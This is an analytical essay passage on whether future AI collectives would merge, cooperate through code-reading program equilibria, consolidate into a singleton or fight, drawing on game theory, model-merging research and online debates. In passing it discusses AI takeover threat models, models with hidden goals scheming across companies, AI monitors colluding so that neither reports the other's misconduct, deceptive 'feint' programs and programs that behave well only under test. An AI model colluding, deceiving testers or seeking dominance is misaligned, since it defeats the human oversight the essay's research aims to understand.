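Supporters of the idea reply that AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and optimise a weighted average of the outputs. AIs whose goals were easy to isolate could merge with each other and might outcompete the rest. Two AIs could also negotiate a compromise and train a successor on it without writing down a formula, though both would still have to judge whether the training had worked.

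*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests an alternative to merging. It argues that only narrow agents can negotiate by revealing their utility functions or source code. AIs built on language models could instead make commitments based on their values, which cover the outcomes they care about and the norms they will follow in many situations. This might give two collectives some of the trust they need while leaving them separate. But an agent could falsely claim to have principles, and the paper leaves open how to prevent that.

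### Whether today's AIs can merge

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects to the idea that AIs will soon combine into one agent and take over. He expects AIs' ability to coordinate to grow gradually, and power to concentrate gradually as a result, so people could notice the harm and respond before it became extreme. He thinks AIs will coordinate only modestly better than people do by the time humans hand over control, and that smarter successors can deal with any later problems. He also points out that today's AIs cannot merge.

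One reply is that engineers already merge models routinely. According to *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026), they often train separate versions of a model for skills such as mathematics and coding, then combine the versions' network weights. The simplest method is to average the weights. Barnett answered that by merging he meant combining two agents into one that pursues both sets of values. He doubts that averaging weights can do this reliably.

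Research on model merging partly supports him. Small changes in the mixture can produce qualitatively different behaviour, and changes made for one objective can interfere with those made for another. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) tested merging on models trained with different balances between a reward score and harmlessness. On average across both scores, the merged models came closer to the directly trained models than the nearest existing models did. But when the target was a weight of 0.9 on reward, the merged model fell well short. Two rivals could not rely on such a method to carry out a treaty. In the worked example, moving A's weight from 0.69 to 0.71 changes the choice from Z to X and leaves B with nothing.

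Other replies challenge Barnett's case for leaving the problem until later. The limits of present models are weak evidence about future agents that can design their own successors. A gradual rise in coordination could still end with AIs acting as one agent, and smarter successors might find no solution. People have also noticed dangers early and failed to act, as with climate change. These replies weaken Barnett's case, but they do not show that a merger is close.

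If Barnett is right that coordination will improve gradually, some AIs will probably be able to merge before others. Current techniques suggest that closely related models would merge first. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) describes a method that trains specialist models from a shared starting point so that their weights stay close enough to combine. Models from two rival companies usually have no such starting point. If that remained an obstacle, each company's AIs might merge among themselves long before they could merge with the other company's, leaving two united groups facing each other.

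### Joining minds without joining goals

*Coalescing Minds* (2012), by Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola, considers a different kind of union, in which artificial connections link two or more brains. The connections might only improve communication, or they might turn several minds into one, like a split-brain operation in reverse. People might also share memories without merging permanently. Sotala and Valpola thought one route could be an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work together. Linking minds this way would not necessarily merge their goals. Two linked AIs could know each other's every thought and still both want the same electricity. Nor does merging goals require a link, since A and B could build an agent that chooses Z without sharing any of their memories. A link might still help AIs merge their goals later, because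 each could see more of what the other wants.

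## How reading each other's code can make cooperation safe

Two collectives that cannot merge might still make their promises binding by showing each other the programs that will act for them. Suppose A and B each submit a program to decide whether to respect the electricity deal or sabotage it. Before choosing, each program receives the other's source code, the written instructions that determine its behaviour. The programs play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once. The payoffs are again 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

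The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that cooperation can be stable in this game. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. His example is a program that compares its own text with its opponent's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If both sides submit it, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1, and the same holds for B, so neither side gains by switching.

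### Cooperating only with exact copies

Copies of one model could use this method easily, but rivals would struggle to. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the two sides will defect if one program has an extra comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the AI researcher Caspar Oesterheld gave another example. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both had the same idea, but their programs will defect against each other.

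The two sides could agree on a text beforehand, or give their programs a list of acceptable opponents. Either way, people have to settle in advance who will cooperate with whom. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". This is close to the borg-versus-borg outcome, because programs that share a text cooperate fully with each other and not at all with other programs.

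### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that responds to what its opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that are certain to cooperate back.

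Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This outcome is harder to predict, because each program needs a proof about the other, whose choice depends on a proof about the first, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

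Löb's theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that can express statements about their own proofs. Write ⊢ *P* for "the system proves *P*", and □*P* for the statement, inside the system, that a proof of *P* exists. The theorem is:

If ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then ⊢ *P*.

In words, if the system can prove that *P* is true if *P* is provable, then the system can prove *P*. The condition does not hold for every statement, even though a proof is supposed to guarantee truth. Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway.

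Now let *P*₁ be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and *P*₂ be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The argument has three steps.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 will, so □*P*₁ → *P*₂. For the same reason, □*P*₂ → *P*₁. The system can prove both facts from the programs' code.
2. Anyone with a proof of "*P*₁ and *P*₂" also has a proof of each part. Combining this with step 1 gives □(*P*₁ and *P*₂) → (*P*₁ and *P*₂).
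3. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "*P*₁ and *P*₂" in place of *P*. The system therefore proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each finds the proof, and each cooperates.

Critch and colleagues sketch how the proof avoids an endless loop. It uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Suppose somebody verifies the sentence. Then the agents will cooperate, so there is a proof of cooperation, and FairBots cooperate because of such a proof. This reasoning shows that if the sentence is verified, the agents will cooperate. That is the sentence itself, so the reasoning has verified it, which makes the prediction of cooperation self-fulfilling.

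The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use somewhat different proof systems. A real program cannot search forever, but the argument still works if each program checks every proof up to a high enough length limit.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. A collective that cooperated with everyone would do badly among PrudentBots, even if they could all read each other's code.

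### Small changes that destroy cooperation

Critch and colleagues call the length-limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compared it with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with a high enough search limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems the friendlier program because it cooperates by default and never exploits its opponent. Neither program marks cooperation as the better result, and Löb's theorem works just as well with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so this time the self-fulfilling prediction is that both will defect.

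If the limit is too low for them to find any proof, two CUPODs cooperate. Better analysis can therefore turn peace into conflict. Critch and colleagues argue that human institutions should change their policies before they open their records if they cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other. The same advice would apply to two collectives about to exchange code.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the search limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other, and in their proof system this symmetry means that the two must make opposite moves. Since no program can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. CUPOD therefore gets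 0, the worst possible result, even though DUPOC would have cooperated with a program that had stricter conditions for cooperating.

### Simulating the opponent

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the opponent's move. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

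Suppose ε is 1 in 100. A's program will probably simulate B's, which will probably simulate A's, and so on. Each simulated program has a 1 in 100 chance of cooperating without running another simulation. The chance that the chain goes past *n* levels is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent for 100 levels and less than 0.005 per cent for 1,000. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after an average of 99 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, up to the real one.

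An opponent that always defects gains very little. The program cooperates with it 1 time in 100 and otherwise defects, so the opponent's expected payoff is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, compared with the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds happen only in simulation. A lower ε reduces exploitation but makes the calculation longer.

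This method works on code that nobody understands, because running a program does not require proving anything about it. Oesterheld said on AXRP that his program also cooperates with proof-based ones, so two rivals would not need to use the same method.

Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that with three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. With ε at 1 in 100, every simulation would start 1.98 new ones on average, and the process might never end. Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes the depth of simulation in advance. Each simulated program receives a shortened list, so the simulations must eventually stop.

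Without shared random numbers, collectives cannot enforce some agreements by simulation. Suppose A and B can deter a third collective, C, only by punishing it together. If C defects rarely and at random, A's simulation may show a defection while B's does not, and A then punishes C alone. A group of collectives would therefore benefit from a source of randomness that they all trust.

### Many stable agreements

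Reading each other's code can make an agreement stable without making it fair. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least its "threat point", the highest payoff it can secure when the others try to minimize that payoff. In the electricity game, the threat point is 1. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, since a program that always defects is a best reply to another that does the same.

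Oesterheld described a lopsided case on AXRP in which A's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time if B submits a program that always cooperates, and defects if B submits anything else. With the payoffs used here, A expects 3.8 and B expects 1.8. B accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1. Commitments of this kind can themselves cause conflict, because if B instead submits a program that insists on better terms, both programs may defect even though each can read the other's demands.

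Some evidence suggests that competition would favour the better equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight short, simple programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, in which the programs that earned more became more common. When the programs could read each other fully, every population ended up cooperating completely, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. With a different set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations did so. But this happened gradually, over many encounters, and two collectives that could destroy each other might not have a second encounter.

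### Whether the code can be trusted

Real AIs are much harder to analyse than FairBot. The code that runs a large neural network is fairly short, but the network's behaviour depends on an enormous number of weights. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of such a system. FairBot would defect against an honest AI that it could not analyse. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it rewards agents for cooperating in ways that are easy to verify. A collective might respond by having a small, readable program carry out its treaty obligations, but its rivals would then need proof that the program controlled the power stations.

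B might also show A one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues found that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move the first player chooses, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the game without code-reading. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Testing the program does not solve the problem if it can tell a test from the real event, since it can cooperate in the test and defect afterwards.

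Programs may be able to cooperate with only partial information about each other. In another experiment with the same eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency, meaning how much each program learned about its opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). They also varied how confident a program had to be before it cooperated. When the information concerned behaviour and programs required 80 per cent confidence, at a transparency of 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At 50 per cent confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

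These thresholds depend on the choice of programs, and some of the underlying results assume a particular answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency but without a single threshold. Two AI companies could not use these numbers to decide how much of their models to reveal, but the experiment suggests that inspection could fail completely just below the level of transparency at which it works.

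Duclaux and colleagues worried mainly about too much cooperation. Developers may use one AI to check another, and "cooperating" can then mean that neither reports the other's misconduct. The same openness that lets two collectives keep the peace could help them collude against the people meant to oversee them.

### Making cheating expensive

The methods so far assume that both sides have enough computing power for the analysis. In *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, a 2010 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro considered agents with limited or unequal computing power. One of his examples is a repeated game with a known last round. In theory, players should cheat in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. But to cheat in the last round, a player has to keep count of the rounds, which takes memory and computation. If those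 resources are worth more to the player than the extra payoff from cheating once, the player does better by playing tit for tat throughout.

Omohundro suggested that a weaker agent could impose such burdens on purpose. Computer scientists generally believe that some problems are far harder to solve than to set or check. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard for ordinary computers. The weaker agent could set a random problem of this kind and cooperate only if the stronger one solved it. Solving it would use up computing power that the stronger agent might otherwise have used to outwit its opponent.

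This helps most when cheating itself takes a lot of computation, for example because it requires searching for flaws in the other side's security. A solution shows that the stronger agent has used a lot of computation, but not that it will keep its word afterwards. An agent that could win by force might also refuse to solve the problem and attack instead.

Omohundro also proposed that each side supply its program along with a proof that the program cooperates if the other does. The recipient would only have to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. He thought rivals could use such exchanges to create a "provable peace", with limited surveillance and a constitution that guarantees rights. AI may make the proofs themselves easier to produce. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in the proof-checking language Lean, which took 159,000 lines even for a small collection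 of very simple programs. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of those lines in about two months.

### Language models that read and write programs

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code, as a practical substitute for formal proof of what the code will do. How well this works depends on how accurately the models interpret the code.

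In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models read the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names. It was right 84.2 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not relying on labels. Models were less accurate on strategies with random elements. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate of about one in eight is far too high when a collective might not survive a wrong decision.

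In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the electricity example, and a coin game in which two players collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, a player gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. Each pairing had 10 runs of 10 stages. At each stage, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The new programs then played 10 rounds with access to each other's current code.

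Every kind of agent generally earned most when paired with cooperative agents. The other kinds exploited the cooperative agents moderately, but the deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate which kinds would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

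It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which need only a record of past moves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about one-round games, where reciprocity is impossible and code-reading matters most.

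The deceptive agents were also the only ones that often wrote "feints", programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. A feint cannot fool FairBot, because a sound proof holds however the code is presented. A language model that judges code by reading it has no such guarantee, so rivals who relied on one would have a reason to write code that looks more peaceful than it is.

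## Whether one collective would absorb the rest

If one collective absorbs the rest, it has no rival collectives left to fight, so the machines do not need treaties or readable code to stay at peace. How many collectives survive depends on how large one can grow before further growth stops benefiting it, and on whether rivals or governments can stop it from growing.

### The singleton hypothesis

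Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is more likely true than not. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added multinational organisations and regional alliances. If this trend continues, it ends in a single unit. A catastrophe might speed it up, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

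But large empires have also broken apart, and no step toward larger units has so far produced one without rivals. Bostrom expects better surveillance and lie detection to help a singleton form, while cryptography may make central control harder. Once formed, a singleton might last forever if it could detect every internal challenge.

Millidge also thinks the odds may shift towards a singleton over time, because a world of many agents can become a singleton, which can then prevent a return to many agents. If a singleton has a 5 per cent chance of forming in each decade, the chance that one has formed after 500 years is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. But if the risk instead halves every decade because the surviving collectives get better at defending themselves, the total chance never reaches 10 per cent.

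The writer Tim Tyler, in *The Second Superintelligence*, makes an evolutionary argument for one collective. Cells joined to form bodies, and insects formed colonies. He thinks this process could end with all living things in one organism that fills its whole environment, never reproduces, and has no competitors. But so far evolution has produced many bodies and many ant colonies, not one of each, and these still compete.

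Tyler therefore relied on a second argument, that the first superintelligence would expand before another appeared. Its owner could keep the program on private servers, where competitors could not copy it. An AI with different goals would be a future threat, so the first one would have a reason to stop others from establishing themselves. Tyler thought it unlikely that two would arise at once, but found the idea worrying. He thought they would more likely have incompatible goals and try to eclipse each other than collaborate, as two such machines appear to do in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. He preferred an easy victory for one side because it might cause fewer casualties. He also allowed that an open-source release could start many superintelligences at once and lead to a long period of competition.

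This argument holds only if the leader is far ahead. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, gives a reason to expect followers to catch up with any fixed level of ability. By its conservative estimate, the computing cost of a given AI task falls by three quarters each year. A task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Many suppliers could then offer the same work. But the report makes an exception for adversarial tasks such as computer security, where having the strongest system matters. Cheap AI might therefore keep a weaker collective in business without making it safe from the leader.

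### Why companies stop growing

A collective might also absorb the economy by being more efficient. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that large companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of that cost comes from people wanting different things. If every worker were an AGI with the chief executive's goals, the company would no longer need to audit its staff or guard against their private aims. Unlike a merger, this would not require AIs that can write down their goals.

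Suppose a power company can supply a unit of electricity for $10 but, as the only seller, charges $15. A chipmaker could earn $12 from that unit before paying for it, so it does not buy, and the $2 gain from the sale is lost. The power company cannot simply ask what the chipmaker would pay, because the chipmaker would name a low figure. If copies of one AI with shared goals run both companies, they can tell each other the truth and make the trade.

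Dai saw no reason, as far as output is concerned, why copies of one AGI should not control everything. He thought some countries might nationalise their industries, put one AGI in charge, and out-compete countries that refused. A reader noted that Bostrom had made many of the same points in his book *Superintelligence*. An AI with perfectly loyal parts has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe, so it can keep secrets and pursue hidden plans more easily than a human organisation.

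If Dai is right about countries, the first result would be a few national collectives, each run by one AI. The efficiency of this arrangement would remove rivalry within countries but not between them, and might leave fewer and larger rivals.

In the comments on Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for human-level AGIs that reliably do what their overseers intend. But he was not sure that conflicting aims were the main drawback of size. When he worked in large companies, he did not feel at odds with their goals, but he found their plans too large and complex to understand easily. Copies with identical values would still have to explain such plans to each other.

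Dai replied that a company could run each division like a separate business, with a chief executive who looks for the rare cases where coordinating them is worthwhile. Shah worried that without outside competitors, nobody could tell which divisions were doing badly. Dai thought separate profit-and-loss accounts would show this. Shah pointed out that accounts are less useful if each division is the only supplier in its field, since the company has no alternative to switch to. He nevertheless came to think that conflicting aims were a significantly bigger problem than the others.

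Dai remained somewhat uncertain because Hanson had written that coordination can be quite poor even when values match perfectly. Dai could not find a list of the other causes of poor coordination, and Hanson did not answer when Dai asked.

The LessWrong post *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* compares AIs that read each other's source code to humans who try to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Real AIs are hard to interpret, which is a good reason to doubt that AIs unfamiliar with each other will unite soon. This difficulty matters less for a collective that grows by copying itself and buying its rivals' data centres, because it can replace the rival AIs without understanding them.

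### How cheaper coordination changes the best size

A simple model shows how much the cost of coordination matters. Suppose each member of a collective produces 100 units of output, so *n* members produce 100*n*. Suppose coordination costs *c* times *n*², because the number of pairs who might need to talk grows roughly with the square of the membership. The collective keeps

100*n* − *cn*²

A collective's net output is 100*n* − *cn*², where *n* is the number of members and *cn*² is the output lost to coordination. This is largest when *n* = 50/*c*. If *c* is 1, the best size is 50. A 51st member would add 100 units of output but raise the loss to coordination from 2,500 to 2,601 units, so net output would fall by 1 unit.

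| Coordination cost, *c* | Best size | Output left after coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 250,000 |

Halving *c* doubles the best size. But the formula only gives the size at which one collective should stop adding members, and it leaves out splitting. With *c* at 0.5, a collective of 100 keeps 5,000 units, while two collectives of 50 keep 3,750 each, or 7,500 in total. Large groups therefore need some advantage of scale to make up for the extra coordination.

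Suppose every collective must also spend a fixed 400 units, perhaps on designing its own chips. Splitting a collective in two now doubles that spending. The size that leaves the most output per member is √(400/*c*), which is 20 when *c* is 1 and 40 when *c* is 0.25. A world of 10,000 AIs would then do best with 500 collectives of 20 or 250 collectives of 40, respectively. One collective of 10,000 would do better than two of 5,000 only if *c* fell below 0.000008. In this version, the best size grows as coordination takes fewer resources, but a single collective is best only when coordination takes almost none.

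How coordination overhead grows with membership may matter more than its starting level. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking called the square of the membership a reasonable upper bound, because a leader who speaks at a meeting reaches everyone at once, but he thought large organisations come closer to that bound than people generally assume. If each member only had to stay in touch with a central AI, and this took 20 units per member, the collective would keep 80*n* units and could grow without limit.

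### Central control, markets and uniform groups

Genewein and colleagues think central control could work much better for AIs than for humans. Human organisations need many layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others. An AGI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, and all of them might be copies of the same agent. They could also share information quickly enough for the centre to plan in detail.

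The report also describes decentralised groups in which AIs with their own local incentives trade with each other. Auctions and prices would direct work to the agents best suited to it, and the market might solve problems that no participant understands. Genewein and colleagues think it is more useful to ask which form will arise in which situation, and how people could influence the result, than to predict that one form will win.

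These forms of organisation do not determine how many collectives there will be. A central planner may control only one company, and a singleton could run an internal market. Bostrom allowed that a singleton might increase its internal diversity to help it reach its goals.

A uniform collective might still gain little from size. According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups become more capable mainly because their members can work in parallel and because different specialists can together achieve things that similar people cannot. Copies of one language model can work in parallel, but how much they can also gain from working together, perhaps with different instructions, is an open research question. Genewein and colleagues also say that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial and that the gains often come from parallel work.

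The model's output of 100*n* assumes that members only work in parallel, so doubling the membership doubles production. If specialists made each other more productive, output would rise faster than membership, which would favour larger groups. Dai thought AGI copies could probably specialise while keeping the same values, so he expected AGI collectives to grow larger than Shulman's superorganisms of brain emulations. If copies could not specialise deeply, a group of different AIs might outperform a uniform one of the same size.

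### Antitrust law, and companies run by the same AI

Governments can stop companies from combining by blocking mergers. Shah expected them to keep doing so, and worried more about a government that used AI to escape its voters' control. Dai replied that competition between countries supports antitrust law partly because monopolies make economies less efficient. If one AI could run several merged monopolies efficiently, that competition would instead weaken support for antitrust law. He also thought the law might allow monopolies in different industries to merge, since they do not compete with each other. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would prevent this, but said he would want to ask a lawyer or social scientist.

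They also disagreed about how strongly countries would feel the pressure. Shah pointed out that a less productive country does not disappear as it would under natural selection. Dai answered that it would lose bargaining power and eventually have little influence on the future. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, though he admitted this is also a warning against making predictions from theory. Both accepted that direct military competition would push countries towards central control. Antitrust law does not help much here because no regulator has power over all countries.

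Tyler compared antitrust enforcement to an arms race in cryptography. Regulators look for secret cooperation, and companies use encryption and misdirection to hide it. He thought governments had not done too badly so far, but they had never faced a superintelligent opponent.

Regulators might also mistakenly treat companies as independent because they have different owners. For example, four competing companies might all use copies of one model to make their decisions. If the copies care about each other's success, they could form a single collective. In a debate on LessWrong, one participant thought a few models with hidden goals might run many of the world's companies this way. Another replied that people could identify models that favour each other and exclude them all, because such models would probably start scheming early and often enough to be noticed.

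Shared weights alone would not unite the four companies, as Arbel and colleagues argued. A regulator would therefore need to know which model each company uses and whether the copies help each other in ways that harm their owners.

### Why a successful type may stop spreading

Millidge offers plankton as evidence that harsh competition need not leave one winner. Plankton live in water that is much the same everywhere and compete for the same sunlight, yet there are many species. One reason he gives is that energy spent on one ability is not available for another, so no organism can be best at everything. Another is that each new species creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it. He adds that extra intelligence or size may bring diminishing gains.

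One collective might also fail to absorb the rest because of frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. When one species spreads, others gain more by specialising against it. The same could happen to an AI that runs most of the world's data centres, because attackers would learn more from studying it than from studying a rare one.

Suppose every ordinary AI earns 100 units, while a new type earns 120 − 40*s*, where *s* is its share of the population. The new type earns almost 120 when it is rare, and it spreads until it makes up half the population, where it earns the same 100 as the others. But if it earns 150 − 40*s*, it replaces all the others, because it still earns 110 when it makes up the whole population. Frequency-dependent selection therefore protects variety only when the penalty for being common is larger than the new type's initial advantage.

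Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties unite against anyone taking over. An AI can ignore its rivals only if it is stronger than all of them together, not just stronger than each one. Wars to prevent a singleton could start in the same way.

A collective might plan to eliminate every competitor, which plankton cannot do. Millidge also notes that cells in a body can specialise far more than bacteria, because a liver cell only has to help the liver. A large collective could likewise preserve variety by containing thousands of specialised minds, and still act as one agent. Niches are therefore a better argument against a world of identical AIs than against a singleton.

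### The argument about a Borg-like monoculture

Participants in the same LessWrong debate argued over whether a tightly united group would beat a mixed ecosystem. One of them, an optimist about markets replying to an argument that AI would take over, predicted dozens or hundreds of AI designs, with their copies organised into anywhere from dozens to billions of competing firms. If a cat-food company stopped making cat food and tried to conquer the world, the optimist argued, its competitors would take its customers, and governments that specialise in preventing coups would probably defeat it.

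A critic answered that an AI, unlike a powerful human, can make endless copies of itself, and that if one ruthless agent's copies used all the world's resources, none would be left for anyone else. The optimist replied that everyone else could make copies too, and that copies that failed to cooperate would lose to another agent's copies that did cooperate. The critic said such a system would be more like the Borg and less like a market. The optimist then asked why such a monoculture would outcompete many kinds of agents in many different alliances.

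The critic admitted having no proof that it would be, but argued instead that a dominant group might eliminate others without being a perfect hive mind. Humans cooperate imperfectly and sometimes side with other species against each other, yet they have driven many species to extinction. The optimist objected that groups can choose any degree of cooperation between complete independence and the Borg.

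Neither side had evidence about AIs. The optimist was right that unity alone does not make a group more productive, and the open question about uniform groups supports this. But the critic's example shows that a mixed ecosystem can still lose most of its members to one successful type. If several agents copy themselves, and only the lineages that cooperate well internally survive, competition would leave a few united lineages facing each other. The reply about copying suggests this outcome, which neither side examined closely.

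### Distance and delay

Even a collective whose members are perfectly loyal cannot send messages faster than light. A signal needs about 0.04 seconds to cross a distance equal to Earth's diameter, which would feel like 40 seconds to a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human. Central control would be slow by that mind's standards but still possible, so distance is unlikely to keep collectives on Earth separate. Distant data centres might still need to make quick decisions locally, especially during an attack.

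Delay matters more in space. Millidge imagines a mind spread across a Dyson sphere, a shell of machines that surrounds a star and captures its energy. Light takes several minutes to cross it, so the whole mind might have only one thought every few minutes. Larger minds would be more powerful but slower. A mind that included Alpha Centauri, more than four light years away, would need over eight years to send a question there and get an answer.

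A collective would therefore have to send successors that could act alone for years and trust them to keep its goals. Some might begin copying themselves for their own benefit, which Millidge compares to cancer. The further they travelled, the longer their values could drift before anyone noticed. Bostrom accepted that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. At shorter distances, a collective could create its own rivals by expanding. Millidge suggests that a collective that foresaw this might not send successors.

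## Why rival collectives might fight when both would lose

If no collective absorbs the rest, several will have to share what they all need. They could settle a dispute by fighting, but war destroys things that both sides want. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. Both sides know in advance that fighting will bring losses, so they could agree to the result they expect from a war and avoid those losses. An explanation of war between rational opponents therefore has to show why they could not reach a deal that both preferred. Saying that each side expected to gain from fighting, or that no higher authority could stop them, does not show this. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks the same question about AGIs.

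Fearon set aside wars that irrational leaders start, and wars in which leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He thought the second kind very important in practice. A collective whose members share goals should be less prone to such wars, because no member would gain by sacrificing the others. Close unity might therefore prevent some of them. But the causes Fearon analysed would remain, because they can lead even perfectly united and rational opponents into war.

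### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose collectives A and B dispute 100 units of electricity. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and whoever wins, each side loses the equivalent of 10 units in the fighting. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Both do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 units, which is called the bargaining range. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and their losses from fighting are *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, the range runs from *p* − *c*ᴬ to *p* + *c*ᴮ.

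The width of the range equals the two sides' combined costs. If war cost each side 1 unit instead of 10, A and B would have to agree on a share for A between 59 and 61. A deal would still exist, but a small error about the odds could keep them from finding it. Shulman's superorganisms would have a narrow range because they would care so little about casualties.

Costs widen the range only if the collectives themselves care about them. The ruin of a city, for example, would not widen it if neither side valued the city. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* argues that AGIs will avoid conflicts that are costly to humans unless the conflicts are not costly by the AGIs' own standards, or the AGIs are capable enough to start them but not to avoid them.

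### What each side hides

A and B might disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.4. A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from war, so it demands at least 70. B expects 60 − 10 = 50, so it will concede at most 50. No split satisfies both. At least one of them is wrong, and some deal would still be better than war for both, but neither knows which one.

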